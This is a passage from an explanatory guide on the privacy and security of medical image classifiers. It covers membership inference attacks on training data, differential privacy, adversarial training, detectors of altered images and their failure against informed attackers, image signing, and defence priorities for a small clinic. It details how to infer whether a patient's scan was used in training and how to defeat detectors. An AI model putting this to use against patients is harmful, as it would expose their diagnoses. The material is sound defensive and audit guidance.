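Ben Glocker, a co-author of the study, told Ntumba of Imperial College London that knowing a patient's images were in the training set may reveal little if the model was trained on a broad population, but much more if the patients shared a disease or a hospital. Including images of healthy people for comparison reduces the harm. A quarter of the scans used to train Kermany's limited model were normal, so having a scan in the training set would suggest that a patient had eye disease but wouldn't prove it.

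### How the attack works

A network usually gives the correct diagnosis a slightly higher probability if it has trained on the image. High confidence alone is poor evidence that the network trained on an image, because some images are easy for any network. An attacker therefore has to find out how confident networks are about the image with and without training on it.

To do so, the attacker collects similar images and trains many comparison models, half of them with the target image and half without. The attacker converts each model's probability p for the correct diagnosis into ln(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ for each half. The attacker then submits the image to the target classifier, converts its output in the same way to get t, and calculates

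likelihood ratio = N(t; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(t; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of the bell curve at t. A high ratio suggests that the classifier trained on the image.

Suppose the models trained on an X-ray give its correct diagnosis average log-odds of 3 (a probability of 95%), the models trained without it average 2 (88%), and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the target classifier gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 96%, that output is about 15 times as likely if the X-ray was in its training set than if it wasn't. If one in ten of the hospital's patients is in the training set, the probability that this patient is one of them rises from 10% to about 63%.

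The same numbers show how exposed each image is. The probability that a model trained on the image is more confident about it than a model that was not is

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this example it is 0.92. If the two averages differed by only 0.1, it would be 0.56, little better than guessing.

### Average risk and individual risk

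Knolle and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, measured this AUC for each patient in seven clinical datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ED (emergency department records) | 418,007 | 201,213 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| EMBED (mammograms) | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| FairVision (retinal images) | 28,542 | 28,542 |
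| PTB-XL (electrocardiograms) | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k (skin photographs) | 16,523 | Unknown |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 networks, each on a random half of the patients, so that each patient's data was used to train 100 of them. The networks were small, with about 1.5 million weights, and the researchers took precautions against overfitting. They scored each patient by the highest AUC among that patient's records, because identifying one record is enough to identify the patient.

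The attack did little better than guessing on average across all records. But every dataset contained a small group of patients who were much more exposed than the rest, and in some datasets the attack identified a few of them almost perfectly. So few patients barely change the average. For example, if the AUC is 0.5 for 9,990 patients and 0.99 for ten, the average is 0.5005. An attacker can also tell which patients are exposed, because the comparison models' outputs for their images fall into two clearly separate groups.

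Taking each patient's highest score exaggerates the risk somewhat, because a patient with many images has more chances to score high by luck. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) checked how much luck could contribute by assigning membership at random. One patient in 100 scored above about 0.61, so luck can raise scores slightly but not to near 1.

### Who is most exposed

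Knolle and colleagues compared the most exposed 1% of records with the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed records. Records from Black patients were 31% more common and those from patients with cancer 18% more common. Among the mammograms, findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common, although the networks were trained only to classify breast density.

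Most of the heavily overrepresented groups made up less than a fifth of their dataset. Group size had a weak to moderate correlation with exposure, so it explains only part of the pattern. The mammogram results for race are hard to interpret because breast density probably confounds them.

Exposure increased with model size. On the skin photographs, no images had an AUC of 0.95 or higher with the smallest network. That share rose to one in 10,000 for a larger network of a similar kind, one in 1,000 for a vision transformer given images 64 pixels wide, and one in ten for the same transformer given images 128 pixels wide. The last increase came without a larger design, so the number of weights can't fully explain the pattern. The larger networks also diagnosed more accurately, which makes them harder for a developer to give up.

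None of the seven datasets was small by the standard used here. The closest was the skin collection, where each network trained on about 8,000 photographs, twice as many as Kermany's limited model used. Developers with few images use models similar to the pretrained transformer, so its result of one in ten is the most relevant to them.

The researchers also attacked two public chest X-ray models, using a third public model for comparison instead of training their own, which removes the need for a graphics processor. Across 50,000 X-rays, the attack had average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may have succeeded partly by recognising the hospital.

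### How dataset size changes the risk

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, varied the number of training images. They trained a new last layer on a frozen vision transformer to find cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. The table shows the share of training images that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 10%, 1% or 0.1% of other images as training images. An attacker who guessed at random would flag equal shares of training images and other images.

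| Images per class | 10% wrongly accused | 1% wrongly accused | 0.1% wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 26.6% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| 1,024 | 19.1% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 4,096 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 16,384 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 65,536 | 10.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker's advantage is the share of training images correctly identified minus the share of other images wrongly identified as training images. In theory, it is proportional to 1/√S, where S is the number of images per class, so four times as many images should halve it. In the first column, the advantage falls from 16.6 points to 9.1 and then 4.4, close to the prediction, and after that it falls faster.

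The theory uses a simple classifier that represents each class by the average of its training images. With S images per class, adding one image moves that average by an amount proportional to 1/S, while random variation among the other images moves it by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The attacker has to detect the smaller movement against the larger one, and their ratio is proportional to 1/√S. An image unlike the rest of its class moves the average further, which helps explain why unusual patients are more exposed.

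More training data protects the most exposed images much less than it protects others. The fitted relation implies that halving the attacker's advantage on the single most exposed image takes about 13 times as many training images. The study counted patches rather than patients, and one patient can contribute many patches, so the risk to patients may be higher than the table shows.

Training more of the network appears to increase the risk. With 256 images per class, a ResNet-50 with only a new last layer revealed 7.6% of its training images at the 1% level. Also training small adapter layers throughout the network raised this to 16.4%. This is one comparison, but it fits the warning in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise heavily.

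### Simpler last layers and shorter training

Askari and Golnari trained classifiers on the features of three frozen networks, using chest X-rays from about 5,250 patients for each. They compared a single linear layer with a larger classifier with 512 intermediate units that was trained for 30 epochs. The table shows the results on CheXpert.

| Frozen network | Classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Average attack AUC | Patients with attack AUC of at least 0.9 |
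|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | Larger | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| DINOv2 | Linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 | Larger | 0.715 | 0.827 | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO | Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO | Larger | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

The larger classifiers exposed many more patients without diagnosing any better. Training the larger RAD-DINO classifier for five epochs instead of 30 lowered its average attack AUC to 0.694, the same as for the linear layer, and left its diagnostic accuracy unchanged. On the NIH X-rays, however, using a linear layer or shorter training reduced BiomedCLIP's diagnostic AUC by up to 0.02. RAD-DINO had also seen CheXpert images during pretraining, so its figures may not be typical.

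Patients with many findings or unusual images were the most exposed to the attack. Removing most of the easily readable information about sex, race and age from the features did not reduce the attack's success, so a developer can't rely on a fairness correction to protect privacy.

### Differential privacy

The main protection with a mathematical guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the training procedure, which includes random noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

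P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε measures privacy, not the size of a change to an image. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, an attacker who mistakes 1% of non-members for members can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the limit rises to nearly all members, although real attacks usually fall short of the limit.

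The usual way to make it harder to tell whose images trained a network is to change how it learns from each batch. For each image, the computer calculates a change to the network's weights and shrinks it if it exceeds a set limit. It then adds up the changes and adds random noise to the total. No single image can shift the total by more than the limit, and the noise hides shifts of that size.

Adding noise during training reduces accuracy more when there are few images. The same amount of noise is added to the sum of the images' gradients whether a batch has 100 images or 1,000, so its effect on the average is ten times larger for 100. A developer with 1,000 images could use larger batches, but each image would then be used in a larger share of the training steps, which requires more noise.

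In *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues measured how much differential privacy reduces diagnostic performance on five collections of chest X-rays. They trained every layer of a network with ε below 1, starting from each of three kinds of pretrained weights. The table gives the diagnostic AUC.

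| Collection | Training images | No privacy | Pretrained on chest X-rays | DINOv3 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 15,000 | 0.928 | 0.894 | 0.795 | 0.714 |
| NIH | 86,524 | 0.777 | 0.744 | 0.631 | 0.610 |
| PadChest | 88,480 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| CheXpert | 128,355 | 0.823 | 0.771 | 0.692 | 0.680 |
| UKA-CXR | 153,537 | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.791 | 0.741 |

When the network started from ImageNet weights, training it with a privacy guarantee lowered its performance by between 0.14 and 0.21. Pretraining on chest X-rays reduced that drop to between 0.03 and 0.06, but this pretraining used 170,153 other X-rays labelled with the same five findings, so the network had little left to learn. Few specialties have such a collection, and the guarantee does not cover the patients in it.

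The researchers trained on different shares of PadChest to isolate the effect of dataset size. With all 88,480 images and DINOv3 weights, private training lowered the AUC from 0.895 to 0.756, a loss of 0.139. With 8,821 images, it lowered the AUC from 0.843 to 0.646, a loss of 0.197. With a few thousand images, the loss would probably be larger still, unless the developer has closely matched pretrained weights.

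Private training can also widen performance gaps between patient groups. On PadChest, the difference in AUC between age groups was 0.033 without privacy. With private training, it was 0.070 to 0.094 when starting from ImageNet or DINOv3 weights, and 0.038 to 0.046 after pretraining on chest X-rays.

Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic and cite earlier work in which strong privacy reduced accuracy only slightly. Developers should test whether this holds on their own images, because *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) found that progress on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to medical images. Knolle said hospitals have not widely adopted differential privacy, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

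A developer should also check whether the guarantee covers a patient or a single image. In Knolle's experiments with ε = 1, some patients' scores exceeded the limit that the guarantee implied, because the guarantee covered single records and those patients had several.

Collecting more images is not a practical substitute. Tobaben and colleagues estimate that matching the protection of ε = 1 for the average image takes about 19,000 images per class when the attacker may misidentify only 0.1% of non-members as members. Matching it for the most exposed image takes about seven million per class, even when the attacker may misidentify 10%. Both figures are extrapolations, especially the second, but they far exceed the size of a small dataset.

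### The audit to request before sharing weights

A reviewer should first ask who is in the training set and what membership would reveal about them. If everyone in the set has the same disease, identifying someone as a member reveals their diagnosis, so exposing even a few patients is a serious problem. The developer should also report accuracy on the training images next to test accuracy. A large gap warns that the model may reveal membership, but a small gap does not rule this out.

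The main test repeats the developer's training about 200 times, each time on a random half of the patients. Each split must keep a patient's images together, because Knolle's team underestimated the risk when they split the data by image. When an image's true AUC is 0.5, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.04 with 200 models but would be about 0.13 with 20, which is too large for a reliable list of exposed patients.

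Small datasets make this practical. With a frozen network, the developer only has to calculate the features once. Tobaben and colleagues then trained each model in between a few minutes and an hour on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning the whole network 200 times takes much longer but is still feasible with a few thousand images.

The audit report should include

- the average attack AUC
- the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.9, and the 99th percentile
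- the same figures with membership assigned at random
- each patient's average score as well as their highest
- the diagnoses and patient groups that are overrepresented among the most exposed 1%

The audit models train on only half the patients, so they may leak somewhat more than the final classifier. The square-root relation implies that the attacker's average advantage would be about 40% higher against the audit models.

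If the audit finds exposed patients, the developer can try a linear last layer, fewer epochs or differential privacy, then repeat both the audit and the accuracy test. A good result does not prove that the model is safe, because the audit uses only the classifier's outputs, and someone who has the weights may be able to mount a stronger attack. The developer cannot take the weights back once others have downloaded them.

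## Choosing defences and testing them

Some defences against altered images change how the developer trains the classifier. Others try to detect an altered image before the classifier diagnoses it, or to stop people from altering images. Defences differ in which attacks they stop, how much they cost and what they need to work, and researchers have tested some far more thoroughly than others.

### Adversarial training

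In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst permitted change δ to each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ(x + δ) is the network's output for the altered image, y is the correct diagnosis and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it by running a PGD attack on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights using the altered images. With ten PGD steps, this takes about ten times as much computing as standard training, according to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*.

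*Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Umrao and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarial training on three cancer classifiers, for lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI. Each classifier was a pretrained VGG16 fine-tuned on a small dataset of about 1,700 CT, 1,100 mammogram or 2,700 MRI images. During adversarial training, half the images in each batch were adversarial.

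| | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Largest fall under attack | 49.8 points | 52.9 points | 87.3 points |
| Largest gain from adversarial training | 42.9 points | 35.7 points | 73.2 points |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.002, ordinary training | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.002, adversarial training | 67.7% | 63.4% | 87.2% |

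The last two rows give gains of 40.8, 35.7 and 62.9 points, so the largest gains for CT and MRI probably come from another value of ε. The defence helped less as the changes grew, and none of the classifiers regained its original accuracy under attack.

These results probably overstate how well the defence works. At its lowest, accuracy under attack was about 26%, 24% and 6%, almost exactly the share of unaltered images that each classifier got wrong. This would happen if the attack reversed every answer, because the wrong answers would become right. An attacker who knows the correct diagnosis would leave the wrong answers alone, and accuracy would fall to about zero. This flaw would also raise the scores of the adversarially trained classifiers.

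*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* used AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks, with an epsilon of 4/255. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the paper's five collections. The corrupted images have blur, noise, altered contrast or similar faults.

| Images | Training | Unaltered | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 0% | 24.9% |
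| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 57.5% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 0% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 59.0% | 60.9% |

Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points and gave between 57% and 74% accuracy under attack. It also improved accuracy on corrupted images in four of the five. That could matter more to a clinic than resistance to attacks, since poor images are common. However, the ordinary networks were not trained on corrupted images, and adding some to their training data might give much of the same benefit with less computation. All the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the networks started from random weights.

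The loss of accuracy from adversarial training varies between datasets. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared seven training methods on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered ultrasound images but not on unaltered X-rays. On mammograms, its accuracy under attack was mostly no more than five points higher than that of ordinary training. Adversarial training alone also left the X-ray and ultrasound classifiers sensitive to changes in contrast. The paper's own method, which adds images with altered contrast and penalises inconsistent predictions, reduced both problems but still lost some accuracy on ultrasound.

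The X-ray result is weak evidence that the defence is free, because the task used merged COVID-19 data, which are prone to shortcuts.

### Why few images make it harder

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in a simplified setting, resisting attacks takes more training images than ordinary accuracy does. Each image has d pixels. Images of ill patients equal a fixed pattern plus random noise, and images of healthy patients equal the negative of that pattern plus noise. The pattern's values are typically about 1 in size, and the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4), so no single pixel is informative.

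A simple classifier flips the sign of the healthy training images, averages them with the others, and uses the average as its weights. With n training images, each weight is the true pattern value plus noise of about σ/√n. On a new image, this noise raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so it mostly cancels out. Even one training image is enough for an error rate of at most 1%.

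An attacker can align a change with the leftover noise at every pixel, so that nothing cancels out. This moves the score by roughly ε × d × σ/√n, while the true pattern contributes about d. The classifier is safe only if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which requires n to be larger than about ε²σ², and therefore proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other training method can do much better. The number of images needed lies between

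c ε²√d / log d and c′ ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. The formula covers values of ε up to a quarter of the pattern's typical size, though for very small ones a single image is still enough.

For a square image, √d is the width in pixels, so doubling the width roughly doubles the number of training images needed. Doubling ε quadruples it. Going from 32 pixels to the more usual 224 would multiply the number by about seven, which is a reason to expect worse results on full-sized medical images than on the tiny ones in the table above. A clinic can't use the formula to work out how many images it needs, because real images are not a fixed pattern plus noise. The paper also describes a second simplified setting, with nearly black-and-white images, where a slightly different classifier doesn't need the extra training images.

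Schmidt and colleagues found a similar result with real pictures when they adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. The network correctly classified nearly all the attacked training pictures and about 87% of the unaltered test pictures, but only 47% of the attacked test pictures. It had overfitted to the attacks on its training set, and this problem will probably be worse for a developer with 1,000 images.

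### Whether unlabelled or synthetic images help

A hospital with 1,000 labelled images may have many thousands without labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in Schmidt's simplified setting the extra images don't need labels. The developer can label them with an ordinary classifier, then train a second classifier on all the images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar result, in which one labelled image suffices if there are enough unlabelled ones.

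Adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures to CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack by more than five points over the best earlier methods. On photographs of house numbers, Carmon and colleagues gained 4 to 10 points, within one point of the gain from using the real labels. These gains required large numbers of similar pictures and an accurate first classifier to label them. A medical classifier trained on few images would mislabel more of the new images and pass on any shortcut it relied on.

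Training on synthetic images is now standard in research on everyday pictures. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that all the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, use generated images, although differences between generated and real images limit the benefit. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) improved resistance further by also training with the image generator's internal features. They tested this on CIFAR and ImageNet, not on medical images.

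The evidence for medical images is more limited. *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) generated extra images for classifiers that had very few real ones to train on. Its own method reliably improved accuracy, but several existing methods sometimes did worse than using the real images alone. The paper tested the classifiers against noise, which is much easier to resist than an attack. Developers can reasonably try unlabelled images from the same scanners first, and should treat synthetic images as experimental.

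### Detecting altered images

A detector examines each image before the classifier's answer reaches anyone and flags those that look altered. One kind measures how closely the network's scores for an image resemble its scores for training images of the same class:

K(x) = average over x′ of exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²)

z(x) is the network's scores, x′ runs over the training images in the class, and σ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. An attack often produces scores unlike those of any genuine image, so K is low.

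Ma and colleagues reported that this detector separated altered from unaltered images with an AUC of at least 0.99 for all four attacks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. A method that measures the spacing of an image's nearest neighbours was less reliable, with an AUC of 0.65 for the one-step attack on skin photographs.

They also reported that detectors trained on one attack recognised the others perfectly. But they used the same original images for training and testing, changing only the attack, so leakage may explain part of that result.

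Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested five detectors on the same three types of cancer image. At an epsilon of 0.004, a detector based on ResNet-50 correctly sorted 100% of the CT images, 100% of the mammograms and 90% of the MRI images. The detectors missed more images as the changes to the images got smaller, though smaller changes also fooled the classifiers less often.

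The study then compared detection with adversarial training on equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images.

| Defence | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The comparison favours the detector because it excludes the attacked images that the detector flagged. In a clinic, someone would still have to diagnose the patients in those images, as happened in Thailand with patients whose images Google's system rejected.

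Detectors also raise false alarms. If one flags 5% of unaltered images and a hospital takes 10,000 images a year, staff would have to investigate about 500 false alarms a year. Even if ten images had been altered and the detector caught them all, only about 2% of its alarms would be for altered images.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

The attacks in Ma's and Joel's studies targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a change that fools both. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) tested five published defences against such attackers, keeping the changes as small as in the original studies. The table gives accuracy on classification tasks.

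| Defence | Images | No attack | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack that allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Several networks averaged, with adversarial training | CT slices | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Noise removal | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra layers meant to resist attack | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50.0% | 22.9% |
| Detector and adversarial training | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
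| Detector and adversarial training | Kermany's retinal scans | 99.0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

All five defences failed. The first detector's AUC fell from 0.97 against the original attack to zero against the informed one. It relied on the network's final layers, much as Ma's best detectors did. Levy's team did not test Ma's detectors, but there is little reason to expect them to withstand an informed attack.

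Levy and colleagues conclude that such defences "provide no security", which is a little too strong. Most of these attackers had full access to the classifier and its defence, and a detector might still catch someone who uses standard software and doesn't know the detector is there. For two of the defences, the team also had to use a different network because the original design performed poorly on the team's data. But developers can't assume that attackers will remain unaware of a defence, so results against uninformed attackers don't show that a classifier is secure.

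Adversarial training did not protect the averaged networks, but other adversarially trained networks kept at least 57% balanced accuracy under AutoAttack. The studies used different images, perturbation sizes and training procedures, any of which could explain the difference. Adversarial training partially protects against small changes of the kind used in training, but not against a forged tumour.

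### Signing images and controlling access

Levy and colleagues recommend securing the image archive and digitally signing images instead. To sign an image, the scanner calculates a short summary of the file, called a hash, and encrypts it with a secret key. The classifier's software decrypts the signature with a matching public key, recalculates the hash and compares the two hashes. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash, and nobody can forge a new signature without the secret key.

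Digital signatures reveal changes of any size to a signed image, including forged tumours. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them. Signatures don't reduce diagnostic accuracy and require no training images.

A valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. It gives no protection against ink on a patient's skin, a false name entered at the scanner or someone who has stolen the secret key. The software has to check the signature on the original file, because resizing or compressing the image breaks it. A hospital also needs a rule for unsigned images, such as those from older scanners or other hospitals. If the classifier accepts them, an attacker can alter a signed image and remove its signature to avoid the check.

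The underlying cryptography is well established, but Levy and colleagues proposed using it here without testing it in a hospital. Access control measures such as separate logins, encryption and prompt updates are also standard practice, and the interception of unencrypted scans in Mirsky's hospital test showed why they matter. But none of the studies described here measured how many attacks on classifiers these measures prevent.

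### Records of where data and weights came from

A provenance record lists the source of each training image, who labelled it, every later change, and a hash of the file. The developer should also record the source and hash of any downloaded weights. Checking the files against these hashes before each round of training reveals any that someone has altered or replaced since the record was made.

The record takes little work to keep for a small dataset, but it can't show that the files were sound to begin with. An image poisoned before it was hashed will still match its hash, so the developer also needs to screen the images for poison. The record is most useful after an incident, when the developer can use it to find which images a suspect contributor supplied and which versions of the classifier were trained on them. No experiment here tested the record's value against poisoning, so this assessment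 rests on reasoning alone.

### Asking a second model

Another defence is to run two classifiers on each image and have a doctor review every case on which they disagree. This works best when the classifiers have different architectures, starting weights and training images, because attacks transferred less well between such classifiers in Bortsova's experiments. A pair built from the same public network offers much less protection.

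If two classifiers are each 95% accurate on a two-class task and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of ordinary cases. Real classifiers share some errors, so they usually disagree less often. The extra reviews are useful because one of the two classifiers must be wrong in each of these cases.

Levy's team reduced the accuracy of the averaged networks to 0%, which shows that adding models doesn't stop an attacker who can study them all. The team did not test whether disagreement between models could be used to detect an attack. That approach is promising against an outsider who can't access the second model, but it is unproven.

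### A radiologist's review

Human review works better against some altered images than others. Zhou and colleagues, who tested radiologists on forged mammograms, argue that radiologists may easily catch attacks that add invisible noise, because the noise changes the classifier's answer but not the visible anatomy, so the two no longer match. Their argument holds if the radiologist reads the image before seeing the classifier's answer. The patient then gets at least the care they would have had without the classifier.

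Forged anatomy is much harder to detect. The five radiologists in Zhou's study missed many of the altered mammograms, and training did not clearly help. After they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, two of the five became significantly worse at recognising real ones.

The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a newer test with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI. Before learning the study's purpose, only 41% of the radiologists noticed the generated images without prompting. Once they knew, they distinguished real from generated X-rays with 75% accuracy on average, and years of experience made no difference.

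An accuracy of 75% would be of little use for routine screening. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake and radiologists were right 75% of the time about both real and fake X-rays, they would wrongly suspect about 250 real ones for every fake. The study recommends cryptographic signatures at capture and invisible watermarks, but tested neither.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it can stop | Main cost | What it needs | Evidence |
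|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Some small changes | Often 2 to 12 points of accuracy, ten times the computing | Many images | Tested, partial protection |
| Detector | Attackers unaware of it | False alarms | Examples of attacks, for most types | Tested, failed against informed attackers |
| Signed images | Any change after capture | Setting up and protecting keys | Scanners and software that support it | Proposed for classifiers, not tried in these studies |
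| Access control | People without permission | Staff time | Hospital IT staff | Standard practice, effect on these attacks unmeasured |
| Provenance records | Later changes to training data or weights | Record keeping | Hashes of trusted files | Proposed |
| Second model | Attacks that don't transfer | Extra reviews | A genuinely different model | Averaging failed, disagreement untested |
| Radiologist's review | Answers that don't fit the image | Reading time | A reading made before seeing the answer | Tested on forgeries, with mixed results |

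### Testing a defence before relying on it

A buyer should first ask whether the developer tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Levy and colleagues recommend that researchers attack their own defences and publish the results. For adversarial training, the developer should report sensitivity and specificity on unaltered images before and after the training, and results at larger values of epsilon than those used in training. For a detector, the developer should report the false-alarm rate on images from the buyer's own scanners.

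Staff should try out the signature check on a test system, using copies of image files. They can change one pixel in a signed file, remove the signature from another and attach a valid signature to the wrong image. The classifier's software should reject all three. Staff should also submit a few hundred ordinary images, because people will be tempted to switch off a check that rejects many genuine files.

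### A clinic with 1,000 labelled images

Suppose an eye clinic has 1,000 labelled retinal scans, each from a different patient, and 200 of them show urgent disease. Starting from a publicly available neural network, it has trained a classifier to prioritise scans for an ophthalmologist, who eventually reads them all. The clinic sees 5,000 patients a year.

The clinic should start with the archive by giving each member of staff a separate login, limiting who can change stored images and encrypting scans in transit. It should also ask its suppliers whether the scanner can sign images and whether the classifier's software can check the signatures. These measures protect against invisible noise, forged disease and swapped scans, and they use none of the clinic's scarce labelled images.

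Next, the clinic should limit the harm from wrong answers. If an attack makes an urgent scan look normal, the patient waits longer, but the ophthalmologist still reads the scan. A rule that someone reads every scan within two days would limit the delay, whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it. The clinic can then record the hashes of its images and weights, and check all 1,000 images for signs of poisoning. It can leave differential privacy until later unless it plans to share the classifier.

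Adversarial training should come later, if at all. On the retinal scans in the earlier table, it cost 10.3 points on unaltered images and gained 59 points on attacked ones. If s is the share of scans that someone attacks, the gains outweigh the losses only when

59 × s > 10.3 × (1 − s)

This requires s to be above about 15%, or roughly 740 of the clinic's 5,000 scans a year. With a loss of two points, the smallest in that study, s would still have to be above about 3%, or 150 scans. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, although an attacker would choose which patients to target. But an attack on hundreds of scans a year is hard to imagine at a clinic where nobody gains from a wrong answer.

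The clinic would also struggle to measure how much a defence reduces the classifier's sensitivity. If the classifier finds 54 of the 60 urgent scans in a test set of 300, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 80% to 95%, so a loss of five percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

The order of defences changes if outsiders supply the images and the classifier's answer releases a payment, as in the example of the dermatologist and the insurer. The dermatologist controls the camera, so a signature is weak evidence that the image is genuine, and perhaps nobody else looks at the photograph. The insurer should have its own doctors examine a random sample of patients in person, and adversarial training may be worth adding.
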